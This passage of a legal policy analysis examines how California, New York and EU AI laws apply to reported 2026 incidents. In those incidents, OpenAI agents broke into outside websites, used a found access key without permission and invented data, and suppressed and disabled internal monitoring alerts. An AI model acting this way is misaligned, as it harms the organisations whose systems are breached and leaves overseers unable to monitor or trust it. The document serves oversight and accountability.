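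The answer is much clearer under the Code, whose list includes cyberattacks. OpenAI could hardly call an attack unprecedented and also say that it was not serious. One of the models was unreleased, and the AI Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the market. But the Act's recitals refer to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", and the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released. OpenAI therefore probably had to report to the AI Office by 26 July. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it is not publicly known whether these included the AI Office.

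If OpenAI had only filed a report in California, the public would have learned less than it did. The report would have been confidential, and the state would have had no duty to tell Hugging Face whose models had attacked it. OpenAI's announcement reached everyone on the same day, but the company had less to lose by then because Hugging Face had already revealed the attack and begun looking for the culprit.

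### The Medicare website

The break-in at the Australian statistics website was clearly not reportable in California. It injured nobody, it caused no catastrophe, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. It would not have been reportable under New York's law either.

Under the European Code, OpenAI had to report the breach only if it was serious. The agent broke into a government website, which is a kind of cyberattack, but it saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names. If the breach was serious, OpenAI was late. Even if it first noticed the activity on 31 August, its report would have been due on 5 September, five days before it emailed the Australian government. OpenAI said it had spent the time validating the facts. That would be a better excuse under California's wording than under the Code's, because the Code requires only suspicion.

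The email might have met California's much longer deadline. A report on 10 September would have been on time if the event had counted as a critical safety incident and OpenAI had discovered it on or after 26 August. The delay that Prime Minister Albanese called "way too long" could therefore have been within California's limit.

None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to notify Australia. Companies report to authorities in California, New York or the EU, and only the states' 24-hour rule requires them to contact an authority with jurisdiction over the danger. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a company to notify a victim, but these three do not. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments will want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. For now, governments outside the United States and the EU depend on their own laws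 or on the developer's goodwill to learn of incidents.

### The suppressed alerts

In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California refers to a report the company published in early October. According to the Associated Press, the state says OpenAI had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

This incident is not known to have harmed anyone outside the company, but it is the closest of the three to what SB 53 covers. The agents interfered with the developer's monitoring, which the deception clause specifically mentions, and OpenAI was using them in its own work. Three points remain arguable.

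The first question is whether the agents suppressed alerts during their ordinary work or only when researchers were testing whether they could, since the exception would cover a test of that kind. The second is whether they deceived anyone. Switching off an alarm is not obviously lying, but hiding an alert so that staff believe all is well comes close. Finally, OpenAI would have to decide whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Companies rely on monitoring to catch a model's most dangerous behaviour, so a model that can escape it is riskier whatever it is doing at the time. But if the agents were only clearing an obstacle to some routine task, and other safeguards would have caught anything worse, OpenAI could argue that the increase was small.

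If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15 days after discovering it to tell Cal OES. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did so. The published report would not be enough, because SB 53 requires a filing with the state even when a company has already told the public.

The Code probably did not require an incident report, because a model that evades monitoring without further consequences has not caused any of the harms on the European list. But if a company had justified releasing the model partly on the grounds that it could monitor it, the discovery would have given the company reason to think this justification no longer held, and it would have had to update its Model Report.

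### Whether anyone has filed

Eleven months after the duty took effect, no report of a critical safety incident to Cal OES appears to be publicly known. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so developers may still have filed some. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that none of the frontier companies had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

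A lack of reports could therefore mean that companies complied fully, misread the definition, or ignored the law. Cal OES's first yearly account, due from January 2027, may show whether there were any reports, but it will not show which of these explanations is correct if there were none.

The public can also use the state's portal, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack in July, although at first it could not have said whose model was responsible. The law requires Cal OES to review reports from developers but only allows it to review those from the public. With two positions for this work, the office may have to leave some public reports unread.

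### What nobody looks for

The American deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe that one has occurred. Neither state specifies how thoroughly a company must look for incidents. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, but it can commit to doing very little.

Suppose two companies each have ten reportable incidents a year. One reviews all of its agents' logs and finds nine. The other reviews almost none and finds one. If each reports what it finds, both have obeyed the law, but officials who count reports would think the careful company was nine times as dangerous. The careless company also saves the cost of the reviews. Milgrom warned about this choice to remain ignorant in his work on disclosure, and SB 53 does little to discourage it.

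In the Medicare case, between one and three months passed before any deadline could have started. In the Hugging Face case, Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but the terms of the independent investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. Outsiders therefore cannot tell when OpenAI knew enough to form the "reasonable belief" that would start New York's 72-hour deadline. OpenAI's agents hijacked the German website in May, but the public did not learn of it until Reuters reported it about four months later.

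The Code requires signatories to look for serious incidents by monitoring news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and to give customers and other outsiders a clear way to report them. These measures suit cases where a released model harms members of the public. They would be less likely to detect an intrusion that began inside a company's own test and that the victim had not noticed or could not trace.

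### Proposals to widen the law

OpenAI asked California to address part of this problem. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, covered the request on 25 August, a little over a month after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that the law require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models circumventing a developer's own security.

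A duty to monitor would prevent companies from avoiding the discovery of incidents by not looking. The proposed definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, because the models used stolen credentials to enter another company's systems. It fits the Medicare case only if internal file names and unpublished statistics count as confidential. It would probably miss the suppressed alerts, which involved no third party and came from agents that OpenAI was already using. The part of the proposal that Engadget quotes also concerns monitoring. A monitoring rule would need a wider reporting rule, or companies would find more incidents without having to tell the state about them.

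OpenAI may have wanted this proposal because a duty to monitor for one kind of incident would be easier to comply with than the audits and shutdown requirements in SB 1047, the stricter 2024 bill it had opposed. Still, the proposal would have created evidence about OpenAI's own failures as well as its rivals', which few companies ask for without pressure.

The California Legislature had little time to consider it before the session ended on 31 August. Lawmakers passed dozens of AI and privacy bills that day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. SB 53's definitions and its 15-day deadline were still in force in November.

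Newsom's September order also asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including attacks like the recent ones, according to CalMatters. The recommendations followed two months later, and Cal OES, whose official had said that the Hugging Face attack did not qualify, was consulted on them. They would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

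The shorter deadline would help in an emergency and make California quicker than New York. But it saves at most 13 days, far less than the months in which OpenAI did not know about the Medicare breach. A company reporting within 48 hours will also know less about what happened, so the change would work better with compulsory follow-up reports like Europe's. The panel's separate recommendation of independent testing throughout a model's training and development would do more about undiscovered incidents, because somebody else could notice them.

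Legislators would also have to define loss of control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the phrase after the Hugging Face attack. She argued that the system was carrying out a task it had been given, and that people were mistaking a faulty reward function (the measure of success a model learns to pursue) for autonomy. Her distinction matters for explaining the attack, but it would make a poor legal test. A company could nearly always say that its model was pursuing its assigned task, and an official would need access to the model's training to dispute that.

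A rule could avoid the argument by describing the event, for example by requiring a report whenever a developer's model enters an outside computer system without permission, whatever the model's reasons. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare break-in, the hijacking of the German website and the cases in which Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations. The rule could also require a report whenever a model disables its developer's monitoring outside a test, which would cover the suppressed alerts without anyone having to decide whether the model had been deceptive.

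A Cal OES spokesperson made a fair counterpoint in telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". If companies had to report every time a model did something unexpected in a test, they would overwhelm the office with trivial reports, much as the banks in Takáts's model overwhelmed the government. Both triggers suggested here would be narrower than that, though nobody outside the companies knows how many reports they would produce.

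California legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). New York's office could ask for more detail about the incidents its act already covers, but the state's legislature would probably have to change the definition of an incident.

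## What a false or missing report costs

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty for not publishing or filing a document the act requires, making a false statement, not reporting an incident, or not following its own framework. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it brought its claims under older, broader laws and not under that penalty clause. For now, most of the liability a developer could face for a bad report comes from those older laws.

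### The false-statement rule

California law bars all frontier developers, whatever their size, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

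The exemption covers a company's statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a team testing a model finds that it can help someone make a nerve agent, and the chief executive, without asking the team, sincerely tells a journalist that it can't. The exemption would not apply, because making the statement without asking was unreasonable.

The rule covers any statement, including a blog post or an interview, but only on certain subjects. It normally doesn't cover a claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, because that isn't a claim about catastrophic risk as the act defines it. It also doesn't cover claims about AI in general or about a rival's model, so it doesn't apply to most of Dario Amodei's warnings about what AI may do to society. It would apply if he announced that a particular Claude model could design a pandemic virus.

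As worded, the rule covers false warnings as well as false reassurances. A company that claimed its model could black out a national power grid, knowing from its own tests that it could not, would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk. So the law offers a remedy for the fear-mongering that David Sacks alleges, if someone can show that a specific warning was false. That would be hard, because most warnings are forecasts, and a model that never causes a catastrophe may still have been dangerous. An elected attorney general also has little to gain from punishing a company for too much caution, whereas a false reassurance may leave victims who want someone held responsible.

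The act does not define "materially". In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court could apply the same test to a regulator or a member of the public. The court would also have to decide when an opinion is misleading. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. By that reasoning, a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe could still mislead readers by calling it safe without having run the tests they would assume it had run.

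A report can also be misleading because of what it omits, as when a developer publishes two biology tests that its model passed and leaves out a third that it failed. A developer that publishes nothing has made no statement, so it violates the act only where the act required a document or a report.

The good-faith exemption applies to statements, not to missing reports. A company that reasonably but wrongly decides an event is not a critical safety incident, and so does not report it, has broken the law, although a court could consider its good faith when setting the penalty. Filing is therefore safer in doubtful cases. The same kind of pressure led the banks in Takáts's model to report everything, but the act's narrow definition of an incident and its small fines keep the pressure weak here.

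### How large the fines are

Under SB 53, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Only the attorney general can bring a case. Private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review client alert *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so a customer or rival who spots a false report can only alert the state.

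SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that lied about catastrophic risk would break the act, but the state could not collect the penalty from it. The attorney general might instead use California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Courts often treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, and the Legislature specified that SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law.

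New York's final act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's attorney general enforces the act, again against large frontier developers. The version legislators passed in June 2025 had caps of $10 million and $30 million, which some accounts still give.

Europe's fines can be much larger. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

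| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who decides | A court, if the attorney general sues | A court, if the attorney general sues | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice |
| Time a company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes to earn it | 13 minutes | 13 minutes, then 39 minutes | 11 days |

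For a developer that has only just passed SB 53's $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue.

The Commission can also fine a provider that answers a formal request for information with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" material. Because this covers incomplete answers, the Commission can penalize omissions in a way that California cannot. A developer might leave an awkward test result out of its Model Report and argue that the Code did not require it. But once the Commission has formally asked for all the company's results on that subject, the same omission could cost the company 3% of turnover. These powers date only from August 2026, and the Commission must give a provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, so a fine in the first few months was unlikely.

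### What a lie is worth

Measuring SB 53's fine in minutes of revenue makes the law look weaker than it is, because a developer gains from a lie only the difference between its profits after lying and its profits after telling the truth. If a company claimed that outside experts had spent two weeks on a model when they had spent two days, the lie might only save it some embarrassment, and a $1 million fine could outweigh that.

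A lie that avoids a delay is worth much more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false reassurance lets a company release a model a month earlier, that the month is worth $50 million in profit, and that the chance of exposure is 20%. A company that cared only about money would lie unless exposure cost it more than $250 million. SB 53's fine for a single violation would account for at most $1 million of that. A company with $40 billion in turnover could face a European fine of up to $1.2 billion, and a quarter of that would be enough to make the lie unprofitable.

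In the United States, nearly all the deterrence has to come from outside these laws, and so far most of it has come from consumer protection law. State attorneys general can apply general laws against deception to AI companies without new legislation, and they can demand documents and testimony before they file a case, as Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued the company in their own state courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). These cases are about chatbots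 and vulnerable users, not weapons or escaped models. But a company's assurance of safety is part of the alleged offence, and SB 53's good-faith exemption does not apply.

Small penalties per violation can also add up. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the rate at $1,250 per violation, and the court reached roughly 240,000 violations by counting individual marketing communications.

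A company that plans to sell shares to the public has another reason to report accurately. OpenAI was preparing for a listing that could value it at $1 trillion when a group of states subpoenaed it in June, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026). By September the listing had been delayed. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue over material misstatements and omissions in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sold $30 billion of shares and the price fell by 10% when a concealed incident came out, it could face claims of up to $3 billion. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly, so people outside the laboratory have a financial reason to check the company's statements.

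Securities law protects investors, and a danger to the public may not be material to them if it would not affect the share price. Companies also protect themselves by listing a wide range of risks, so a prospectus that warns of catastrophic misuse alongside earthquakes and changes in tax law is weak evidence that the company is worried about a particular model.

Lost trust is the hardest consequence to measure. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* presents the incident-disclosure policy that OpenAI announced in September as an attempt to lay the groundwork for its delayed listing, which suggests that a reputation for candour has some commercial value. But customers can punish a secretive company only if they can find a more open one. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other AI firms have often disclosed their agents'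 breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

### A complaint about three releases

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to keep a promise in its framework (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). The framework commits OpenAI to assessing new models for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to sorting risks into tiers that determine the safeguards. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to the Romanian outlet Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026).

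OpenAI says it complies with the law and publishes its results in its system cards and frameworks. It assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI says the newer document explains how those practices correspond to legal requirements.

That answer works reasonably well for cyber risk, where a reader can match one policy's result to the other's, but less well for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for it, according to the Midas Project. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the assessments it conducted under its SB 53 framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control and did not summarise the result, it may have broken that rule, and if it did not assess it, it may have broken its SB 53 framework. OpenAI could still argue that the system cards covered the subject under another name,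 or that the SB 53 framework did not oblige it to publish tiers.

The dispute also shows that the maximum penalty is uncertain, because the act does not define what counts as one violation. Three releases might count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $3 million, or a court might count each missing assessment separately. The Midas Project cannot take the dispute to court itself, so whether OpenAI's reading is right will remain open unless the attorney general decides to test it. He does not appear to have done so publicly.

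California has a financial reason to hesitate before taking on its largest AI companies. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and about half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI two months after the report.

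### California's suit against OpenAI

Officials of both parties put pressure on OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. In August fifteen states, including Pennsylvania, Texas and Florida, wrote to the company demanding that it preserve its records and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. On September 30 he served a subpoena on OpenAI with further questions about cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

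He sued on 16 November under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants court orders changing OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

The deception claim rests on a contrast between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but deliberately omitted or removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has since admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered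 important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The admission helps the state, but the state would still have to show that the earlier assurances were likely to deceive people.

OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS, that is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The exact size of the gap is unclear. The company's September disclosures described six incidents, including one in which a model used, without permission, an access key it had found online and then invented the figures it could not retrieve. Some of the six may not count as losses of control, and some of the 80 may have been minor. IBTimes UK points out that the 80 are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta called the Hugging Face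 attack "only one of 80 known incidents," which makes them sound more alike than anyone has shown them to be.

The state argues that even this figure may be too low. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI companies had found. It said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the allegations.

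Other companies' failures are not a defence against a claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, though OpenAI has a point about being singled out, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have entered. Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against the companies, not money. The suit tests whether private groups can use general law to reach conduct that SB 53 leaves to the attorney general. The nonprofits may struggle to show that they are entitled to sue, because since 2004 the Unfair Competition Law has required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

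### Why the state did not sue under SB 53

The caption of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The state did not bring a separate claim under SB 53, but SB 53 could enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful business practices.

An official at Cal OES had said in August that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report, which would have weakened any claim that OpenAI failed to report it. A claim under the act's false-statement rule would also have been harder to prove than one under the older Unfair Competition Law, which requires the state to show only that the public was likely to be deceived. Under the false-statement rule, the state would have had to prove that OpenAI's assurances about testing concerned catastrophic risk in the act's narrow sense, and then answer the defence that OpenAI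 spoke reasonably and in good faith. SB 53 also provides only for money penalties, while Bonta mainly wants a judge to control how OpenAI tests its models.

Suing under the Unfair Competition Law instead of SB 53 lowers the maximum penalty for one violation from $1 million to $2,500. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, less than half of what SB 53 allows for a single false statement. They could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every Californian whom the assurances reached. The state may also add an SB 53 claim later, once it has seen more of OpenAI's documents.

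### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, so a company could argue that SB 53 is unconstitutional. There appears to be no public ruling on such a challenge.

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. The federal appeals court that covers California has since ruled both ways on risk warnings. In 2019 it upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made phone shops warn customers that carrying a phone against the body might exceed federal radiation guidelines. In 2023 it ruled that California could not require a cancer warning for glyphosate, a weedkiller, because most regulators doubted that it caused cancer, making the warning controversial.

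Two decisions in 2024 are more threatening. The court blocked part of a children's privacy law that made online businesses assess and report how likely their services were to expose children to harmful material. It also blocked a requirement that large social media companies tell the attorney general how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In both cases, it thought the state was probably making companies give opinions on contested subjects, not just facts about a product.

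SB 53 does not make developers say that their models are dangerous. A developer picks its own thresholds, runs its own tests and reports what it found, and it may conclude that the risk is negligible. Its description of how it secures its model weights is factual information about its business, much like the accounts that companies file with financial regulators. This is a good answer to most of what an opponent could argue, which is that catastrophic risk from AI is at least as contested as the dangers of glyphosate and that the act makes companies assess it on the state's terms.

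The act is more vulnerable to legal challenge where the risk comes from what a model tells its users. Assessing whether a model gives expert help with a biological weapon partly means assessing the information it provides, which is closer to the children's privacy case, while assessing whether a model can break into a computer network is about conduct. If a court struck down only the part about information, the rest could survive, because the Legislature made the act's provisions severable.

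The ban on false statements raises a separate free speech question. The Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a company would have little basis to challenge a penalty for a false safety claim in its advertising. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that a statement loses protection just because it is false. An executive's essay about the dangers of a new model may not be commercial speech. Judges would probably want stronger grounds for punishing an exaggerated warning in such an essay than for punishing a false claim in a brochure, even though SB 53 treats the two alike. The law's good-faith exemption makes both penalties easier to defend.

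### Which kinds of report become costlier

Reassurances carry the most legal risk. A false one can bring a penalty under SB 53, a consumer-protection suit and, for a company selling shares, claims from investors. This ought to make specific reassurances more believable. If a developer states that an outside laboratory ran a named test and that the model failed to complete it, a future plaintiff could try to disprove the statement, so inventing it would be reckless. A general assurance that safeguards are "robust" carries much less legal risk, so lawyers will tend to prefer it, and it deserves little weight.

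A company is unlikely to be penalized for an exaggerated alarm, but an accurate one can still be used against it in court. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own publications, including the October report that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and a later study finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press. Companies that publish such findings now know that a state may quote them in court. This makes a warning better evidence that the company believes it, since a company would not lightly supply material for a lawsuit against itself, but it also gives companies a reason to issue fewer warnings. The state could reduce that effect by aiming its case at the assurances that the reports contradicted. That would not work for the nuisance claim, which does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything.

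Developers risk the smallest penalty when they report nothing. In September OpenAI promised to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters reported, and no law required it to publish most of what it then released. Had it said nothing about the agents that misbehaved in its tests, it would probably have owed California no penalty under SB 53, because few of those incidents appear to meet the act's definition. An investigation by an office that could issue subpoenas brought out the figure of more than 80. A subpoena recovers only what a company has recorded, so a developer that had never counted its lost agents would have had no number to give. SB 53 would penalise it for that only if its own framework had promised to keep count.

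## Employees, victims and reporters who can contradict a developer

Lying or keeping quiet is riskier for a developer when other people hold some of the same evidence. If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, the victim may have records of the intrusion, the developer's engineers have the logs, and an outside firm may have run the test. Any of them could contradict the developer's account or reveal what it left out.

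Suppose ten people could expose a false reassurance, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one speaks up is about 40%, and with fifty people it is about 92%. In the invented example of a lie worth $50 million, a 20% chance of exposure deterred the company only if exposure would cost it more than $250 million. At 40%, any cost above $125 million would be enough. But colleagues do not decide independently, because they share managers and lawyers and often own shares in the company. The same pressure may keep them all silent. Whistleblower laws are meant to remove some of those pressures.

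### Whom California protects

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that bars frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report problems, and from using contracts or policies to stop them from reporting. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says this definition could cover only a company's safety team or extend to everyone who works on information security.

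The chapter's definition of an incident supports the broader reading. It includes theft of model weights that results only in property damage, and it applies to all foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data), however little computing was used to train them. A frontier developer's employee who guards a small model's weights could therefore be covered, even though the company would not have to report a theft of those weights to the state.

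A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not have hurt anyone or involve a violation of any law. The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, a much lower standard than proof.

The employee may tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists. Sophie Luskin, a Princeton researcher, notes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the act does not make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

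Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. Its officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least once a quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. This makes it harder for directors to claim later that they didn't know. But the act does not forbid a company from trying to identify the author of a report, which may be easy if only a few people work on safety.

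An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Suppose a safety researcher writes to the attorney general, and three weeks later her company dismisses her, saying it is shrinking her team. She must show that her letter more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order protecting her while the case continues and can keep it in force during an appeal. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage her colleagues from speaking up.

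It is less clear what a developer would have to pay for retaliating. The act lets a court award attorney's fees but, as Luskin points out, does not mention back pay or damages. LawAI expects that whistleblowers could claim damages under existing law. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is small even for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold.

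Covered employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which existed before SB 53. Officials pass calls to the appropriate authority and must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). From January 2027 the attorney general must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly anonymised account of the employee reports the office has reviewed. These accounts should give the first official indication of whether anyone is using these protections.

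### What the late amendments removed

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and every employee. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed both who qualified for protection and what they could report. Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too.

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft, said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to prove that a danger would cause enough damage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if the law protected too many people, more of them might abuse it, and that the companies worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into public disputes.

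Rosenberg overstates the burden, because the act requires reasonable cause, not a demonstrable prediction. The Public Press also says in a comparison table that SB 53 gives no protection before harm occurs, but the act's wording contradicts this. The threshold for harm is very high, though. A researcher who expects a model to help someone kill 20 people has not identified a catastrophic risk under the act's definition.

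Other employees can fall back on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a state or federal law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with the authority to deal with it. The California Legislature expressly preserved that right in SB 53. The two laws together give this result when someone goes to the authorities:

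| | The company broke SB 53 | The model poses a catastrophic risk, but nobody broke a law | The model poses a smaller danger, and nobody broke a law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Any other employee | Protected by the general law | Not protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court to treat them as an employee.

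These protections work best against false reassurances. A false reassurance can violate SB 53, so an employee in any job may tell the attorney general that a company's published claim about catastrophic risk is untrue. Employees may also report the company if they think it has knowingly exaggerated a danger.

The laws do much less to expose incidents that developers may lawfully keep quiet. Suppose an engineer outside the safety team had learned in May that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 probably did not require the company to report it, so she would have had no breach of the act to reveal. She might have argued that the intrusion violated computer-crime laws, but those usually require intent, which is hard to attribute to a company whose agents escaped by accident.

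### New York, Illinois and Europe

An early version of the RAISE Act prohibited retaliation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per employee (Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*). The final act has no such section. The bill that rewrote the act, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), leaves existing law in place, including section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

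Section 740 is broader than California's rules. It covers former employees and independent contractors and protects reports of any "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022). A New York contractor who feared that a model would help kill one person could therefore tell a public body with legal protection. But many of the people who know the most about frontier models work in California, where New York's labour law is unlikely to help them.

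Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's ban on retaliation and also amends the state's general whistleblower law. METR (2026) notes that the amendment protects good-faith disclosures of violations without specifying who must receive them, so it may cover an employee who tells the press. A federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025 would protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations in good faith, and it sets no minimum number of deaths.

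Whistleblowers can report directly to the EU AI Office through an online tool. The AI Act also extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. Unlike either Californian law, the directive covers contractors, shareholders and board members as well as employees. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. California's general law bars an employer from retaliating against an employee because a family member made a protected report, but SB 53's chapter has no such rule. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

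METR says that employees whose contracts fall under EU law can enforce these rights. A Californian employee who used the AI Office's tool would be in a weaker position, because SB 53 protects disclosures to American authorities. If the employer had signed the Code of Practice's safety chapter, the employee could cite the employer's promise not to retaliate against workers who inform the competent authorities about systemic risk.

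### Reports from the public

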